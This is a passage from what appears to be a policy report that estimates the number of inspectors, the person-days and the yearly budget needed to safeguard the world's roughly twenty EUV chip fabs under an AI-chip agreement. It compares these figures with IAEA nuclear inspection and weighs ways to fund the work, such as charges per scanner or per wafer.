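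The post might not have to be permanent. Inspectors could regularly try to carry test wafers past the scanners and readers at the exits. If the equipment detected every wafer for a year or two, the agency could consider relying on it alone during night shifts. Monitors at missile plants did not have this option, but a wafer is cheap enough to use in hundreds of smuggling tests.

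## Estimating the effort and budget share for the world's megafabs

Keeping one inspector on duty day and night at a fab would take 1,095 person-days a year, slightly more than the IAEA is likely to need at Rokkasho. Chipmakers have or plan about 20 sites with EUV scanners, so an agency for AI chips would need many times that effort. The cost depends on several assumptions, labelled below so that readers can substitute their own.

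### Scanners, owners and sites

ASML sold 44 EUV scanners in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to the *Financial performance* chapter of its annual report. The company aimed to sell at least 60 of its standard model in 2026 and about 80 in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Behind TSMC's High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026).

The number in use worldwide has to be estimated. Suppose that ASML sold 60 scanners before 2020 and between 30 and 50 in each of the next four years. Both figures are assumptions, but sales before 2020 were probably small. TSMC, the largest buyer, had only about ten machines in 2019, according to SemiWiki's *TSMC extends dominance of semiconductors with 56% share of global lithography systems* (2024). The total at the end of 2025 would then be:

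60 + 4 × (30 to 50) + 44 + 48 = 272 to 352 scanners

Another 60 would bring the total to between 330 and 410 by the end of 2026, if chipmakers have not retired any. A few of these are High-NA machines, a newer type that prints finer detail. Four customers were running ten of them in September 2026, and three more were on the way, according to TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026).

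TSMC owns the most scanners. It estimated from ASML's public statements and its own purchases that it had about half of the world's active machines (Cutress, *TSMC*, 2020), and by 2023 its share was 56%. If that share still held at the end of 2025, TSMC had 150 to 200 scanners. The share may be falling, because South Korea accounted for 45% of ASML's sales in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% in the previous quarter.

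At the end of 2024 the next largest owners were Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron, in that order, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Doubling EUV Fleet by 2027* (2025). SK hynix, a Korean memory maker, had about 20 scanners in September 2025, including some for research. In March 2026 it ordered $7.97 billion worth of machines. An analyst quoted in CNA's *SK Hynix to buy $8 billion in ASML chipmaking tools* (2026) estimated that this meant 30 machines over two years.

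No public register lists the sites that have these scanners, so the numbers of sites in the table are assumptions. A site here means all the buildings that one company has in one place.

| Owner | Sites (assumed) | What is known about its scanners |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 5 | 56% of the world total in 2023 |
| Samsung | 3 | Second-largest owner; reportedly buying about 20 more |
| Intel | 3 | Third-largest owner |
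| SK hynix | 2 | About 20 in 2025, with perhaps 30 more on order |
| Micron | 2 | Fifth-largest owner |
| Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker | 1 | Production due to start in fiscal 2027 |
| New Korean sites of Samsung and SK hynix | 4 | None in production yet |
| Total | 20 | |

The 16 existing sites are consistent with Scher and Thiergart's estimate that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips. The four new sites are from Nam (2026), *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans*. SK hynix wants to start production at Yongin, south of Seoul, in October 2027, and Samsung plans to open its own fab there in 2029. Both companies also plan large sites in the country's south-west but have not announced opening dates.

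The number of scanners at the largest site is also not public. With 150 to 200 machines at five sites, TSMC would average 30 to 40 per site. If its largest site had up to twice the average, it would hold 30 to 80, so the example fab's 50 is plausible. The average across all 16 existing sites is about 20, so many of them are not megafabs in the sense used here.

An agency could not ignore the smaller fabs. TrendForce reports that Rapidus plans to start with about 6,000 wafers a month, which would be 360,000 AI dies a month at 60 large dies per wafer. The company hopes to quadruple that output a year later.

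The 20 sites also leave out some places that an agreement might cover. Scher and colleagues point out that China's own emerging supply chain makes some notable AI chips, without the EUV scanners that export controls prevent its fabs from buying. Packaging and testing plants are missing from the count too.

### Person-days for twenty sites

The table compares three arrangements at the 20 sites. Under the lightest, three inspectors visit each site for two days every month. The last two columns use the IAEA's roughly 15,000 days in the field in 2021.

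| Arrangement | Person-days per site | Person-days for 20 sites | All sites as a share of 15,000 | One site as a share of 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two continuous posts | 2,190 | 43,800 | 292% | 15% |
| One continuous post | 1,095 | 21,900 | 146% | 7% |
| Monthly visits | 72 | 1,440 | 10% | 0.5% |

Even with only one post per site, the new agency would do more inspection than the IAEA does worldwide. This would take about as much effort as inspecting 20 large reprocessing plants, which would require 18,700 person-days at the rate Dougherty and colleagues used.

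These percentages are too low because the IAEA's 15,000 days are calendar-days, including time in quarantine, not person-days of inspection. If a resident inspector worked five shifts a week and the two days off also counted as days in the field, 21,900 person-days would become about 30,700 calendar-days, twice the IAEA's total. The fairest comparison is with the mid-2000s, when the IAEA did about 10,000 person-days of inspection a year. Staffing one post at each of the 20 sites would take 2.2 times as many.

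Monthly visits would fit into an existing inspectorate, but each would provide only six person-days, and a full check of the example fab's 50 scanners takes an estimated nine. Inspectors would have to check only some of the scanners each month, or the agency would have to allow 2,160 person-days a year for full checks.

The number of scanners hardly affects the effort for continuous posts. According to Nam, ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and again in 2028. If it makes 60 scanners in 2026, it would add about 180 over the next two years, increasing the world total by nearly half. The agency would need no more posts if chipmakers put all of these scanners into existing sites. If they built new sites with 30 scanners each, it would need six more posts, which would take another 6,570 person-days a year.

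### Two ways to price the work

The quick way to turn person-days into money is to use the IAEA's average cost, which was about $10,000 per person-day in the mid-2000s. Assuming that prices have since risen by half, the figure today would be $15,000:

21,900 person-days × $15,000 = $329 million a year

This price may be too low. The IAEA's average in 1993 was nearly $8,700 with voluntary contributions included. If prices are now 2.2 times as high as they were then, that is about $19,000 today.

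The slower way is to add up the direct costs of inspectors, instruments and laboratories. The table lists the inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Days in the plant per resident inspector | 120 a year, so nine inspectors per post | Assumption |
| Days in the plant per visiting inspector | 60 a year | Roughly the rate of Japan's national inspectors in 2025 |
| Cost of an inspector, with travel and housing | $300,000 a year | Assumption |
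| Instruments | One fifth of Rokkasho's estimated $75 million | Assumption |
| Rise in prices since then | 50% | Assumption |
| Installation and maintenance | One third of the purchase price | Ratio from a simplified scheme for reprocessing plants |
| Life of the instruments | 10 years | Assumption |
| Laboratories | Two for the whole world, at $10 million a year each | Assumption |
| Wafers examined under a microscope | 30 per site each month | Assumption |

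Independent experts proposed the same fraction, one fifth, for simplified safeguards at an existing reprocessing plant. It seems reasonable for a fab because nothing is radioactive and 20 sites can share the cost of developing the software. One fifth of $75 million is $15 million, or $22.5 million at today's prices. Installation and maintenance bring this to $30 million per site, or $3 million a year over ten years.

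The laboratory figure is the weakest because there is no published cost for Rokkasho's laboratory to scale from. The figure also depends on using cameras to check die size on most wafers, so that only doubtful cases and a small random sample go under the microscope.

| Yearly cost for 20 sites | Two posts | One post | Monthly visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | $108 million | $54 million | $7 million |
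| Instruments | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Laboratories | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Direct cost | $188 million | $134 million | $87 million |
| Average-cost method | $657 million | $329 million | $22 million |

For continuous posts, the average-cost method gives more than twice the direct cost. Part of the gap reflects the managers, data analysts, lawyers and trainers an agency also has to pay at headquarters. But the method also overstates the cost of resident inspectors. In 1993 an IAEA inspector averaged 41 days a year inside plants, which at $15,000 a day comes to $615,000 per inspector. A resident who spends 120 days a year in a fab would cost $1.8 million by the same method, although headquarters would not do three times as much work to support her. If the agency budgeted $615,000 for each of 180 resident inspectors, the total would be $111 million,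 not far from the direct cost.

The average-cost method greatly underestimates the cost of monthly visits because it uses the IAEA's average, and the IAEA relied more on people. The method's $22 million would not cover even the instruments, because a fab that inspectors visit for two days a month depends on equipment the rest of the time. A cost estimate for visits therefore needs to include the instruments separately. Compared with single posts, visits save 93% of the person-days but only about a third of the direct cost.

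For one post at each site, a planner might add a third to the direct cost to cover headquarters, which is another assumption. That gives about $180 million a year, or $9 million per site.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone. The starting point is 20 sites with one post each.

| Change | Person-days a year | Direct cost a year |
|---|---|---|
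| None | 21,900 | $134 million |
| 10 sites | 10,950 | $77 million |
| 30 sites | 32,850 | $191 million |
| Two posts per site | 43,800 | $188 million |
| Six posts per site | 131,400 | $404 million |
| Resident inspectors spend 60 days a year in the plant | 21,900 | $188 million |
| A small laboratory at every site, at $5 million a year each | 21,900 | $214 million |
| 300 wafers per site each month under the microscope | 21,900 | $314 million |
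| Instruments as expensive as Rokkasho's | 21,900 | $374 million |
| Host states pay for all instruments | 21,900 | $74 million |

The number of posts per site could add the most to the budget. A post at the edge of the production area works only if everyone leaves through the same few doors. The first phase of SK hynix's fab at Yongin will have six cleanrooms in two buildings, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix places record $8 billion order for ASML EUV lithography machines*. If each cleanroom had its own exit and post, 20 such sites would need 131,400 person-days a year, about 13 times the IAEA's annual total in the mid-2000s. An architect could avoid most of this by routing the exits of several cleanrooms through one changing area. At existing fabs, inspectors might have to staff one exit and rely on instruments at the others.

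The number of sites depends on what governments want to control. Ten might be enough if an agreement covered only the fabs that print AI dies and left out the memory makers. Thirty would allow for some packaging plants and Chinese fabs. Even a complete ban on new AI chips would involve inspection costs. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors would still have to confirm that fabs made only other chips or had closed.

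Sharing laboratories saves $80 million a year compared with a small one at every site. Going from two shared laboratories to one would save only $10 million more and leave the agency without a back-up. The number of samples affects the cost more than the number of laboratories does. To find 1% mislabelling without cameras, inspectors would need to examine 300 wafers per site under the microscope every month. The laboratories would then receive 72,000 samples a year, 120 times the load of the IAEA's main nuclear laboratory in 2012. At the same price per sample, about $2,800, analysing them would cost $200 million a year.

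Contributions from host states help most with the lightest arrangement, monthly visits, which would cost the agency only $27 million a year if the hosts paid for the instruments. Governments can make voluntary contributions to the IAEA for equipment and training but not for inspections, so an agency with the same rule could not ask a host to pay for inspectors' night shifts. Findlay (2016) warns in *What Price Nuclear Governance?* that voluntary money fills gaps at the IAEA but distorts its planning.

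The estimate does not include searches for secret fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a covert fab cannot make frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex to build unnoticed. Governments may still want the right to inspect a suspicious site. Dougherty and colleagues assumed that each such inspection of a nuclear site would take 120 person-days. At that rate, ten inspections a year would add 1,200 person-days. This is about 5% more work for an agency with one post per site, but it nearly doubles the work of an agency that relies on monthly visits. To discourage frivolous requests, Dougherty and colleagues suggest making the accuser pay the full cost, including the host's, if inspectors find no violation. The accuser could post a bond in advance.

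### Why the cost looks large to an agency and small to a chipmaker

According to Findlay, member states held the IAEA's regular budget to zero real growth, with occasional exceptions, for thirty years. Assuming its safeguards budget has only kept up with prices since the mid-2000s, it would be about $150 million today, though this is not a published figure.

An agency with $150 million a year would spend 89% of it on the direct cost of one post at each of the 20 sites. Adding headquarters costs would put it about 20% over budget. The instruments would also have to be in place before inspections began, and would cost $600 million for all the sites, or four years' budget.

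Inspection costs are tiny compared with what a fab's owner invests. SK hynix has committed 31 trillion won, or $21.5 billion, to the first phase at Yongin, according to Tom's Hardware. The table compares that sum with the cost of ten years of inspection at one site.

| Arrangement | Direct cost over ten years | Share of $21.5 billion | Share by the average-cost method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two posts | $94 million | 0.4% | 1.5% |
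| One post | $67 million | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Monthly visits | $44 million | 0.2% | 0.05% |

A continuous post would also cost little compared with the fab's scanners. SK hynix's order works out at about $266 million per scanner if it covers 30 of them. Other estimates range from about $200 million, which TrendForce implies, to more than 300 million euros in *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026). At $266 million each, the example fab's 50 scanners would cost about $13 billion. The price of one would cover the direct cost of a continuous post and its instruments for about 40 years.

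The same bill strains the agency because it comes out of a budget that governments have many reasons to keep small, and most of those governments have no advanced fabs. The IAEA divides its costs among member states using a scale based on the United Nations scale. What Findlay calls a shielding system also reduces what developing countries pay towards safeguards, and he singles out China as a large beneficiary that pays too little. A chip agency that copied these rules would collect much of its money from countries with nothing to inspect. It might collect none from Taiwan, which has many of the scanners but is not a member of the United Nations.

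A charge on the industry would fit the costs better. Sixty scanners at $266 million each come to $16 billion, so a 1% charge on the machines sold in 2026 would raise $160 million, enough to cover the direct cost of one post per site. For comparison, ASML (2026) expects total sales of 43 to 45 billion euros this year. But scanner sales can fall sharply in a bad year, and every existing fab would still need inspectors.

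A charge per wafer would probably be steadier. The example fab makes 1.2 million wafers a year, so its $6.7 million of direct costs would come to $5.60 per wafer, or about nine cents per large die. The same inspection at Rapidus, with its initial 6,000 wafers a month, would cost $93 per wafer. Every fab should therefore pay the same rate per wafer into a common fund, so that small fabs do not pay far more per chip than large ones.

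Even with enough money, staffing the sites would take time. Staffing one post at each of the 20 sites would take about 180 inspectors, nearly as many as the whole IAEA had in 1993, and they would need training before they could work alone at night. Chipmakers typically wait 18 months to two years for their equipment, according to Nam, so if ASML had to report its orders, the agency would have time to hire and train a team before a new site opened.

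Chipmakers have more to lose from interruptions than from the cost of inspection. Assuming the plant loses its value over five years, SK hynix's $21.5 billion works out to almost $12 million a day, whether or not the fab is running. A 14-hour stoppage would therefore cost as much as a year of inspection. Operators would have good reason to pay for spare code readers and an extra inspector on the busiest shifts if that kept finished wafers from being held up at the exit.
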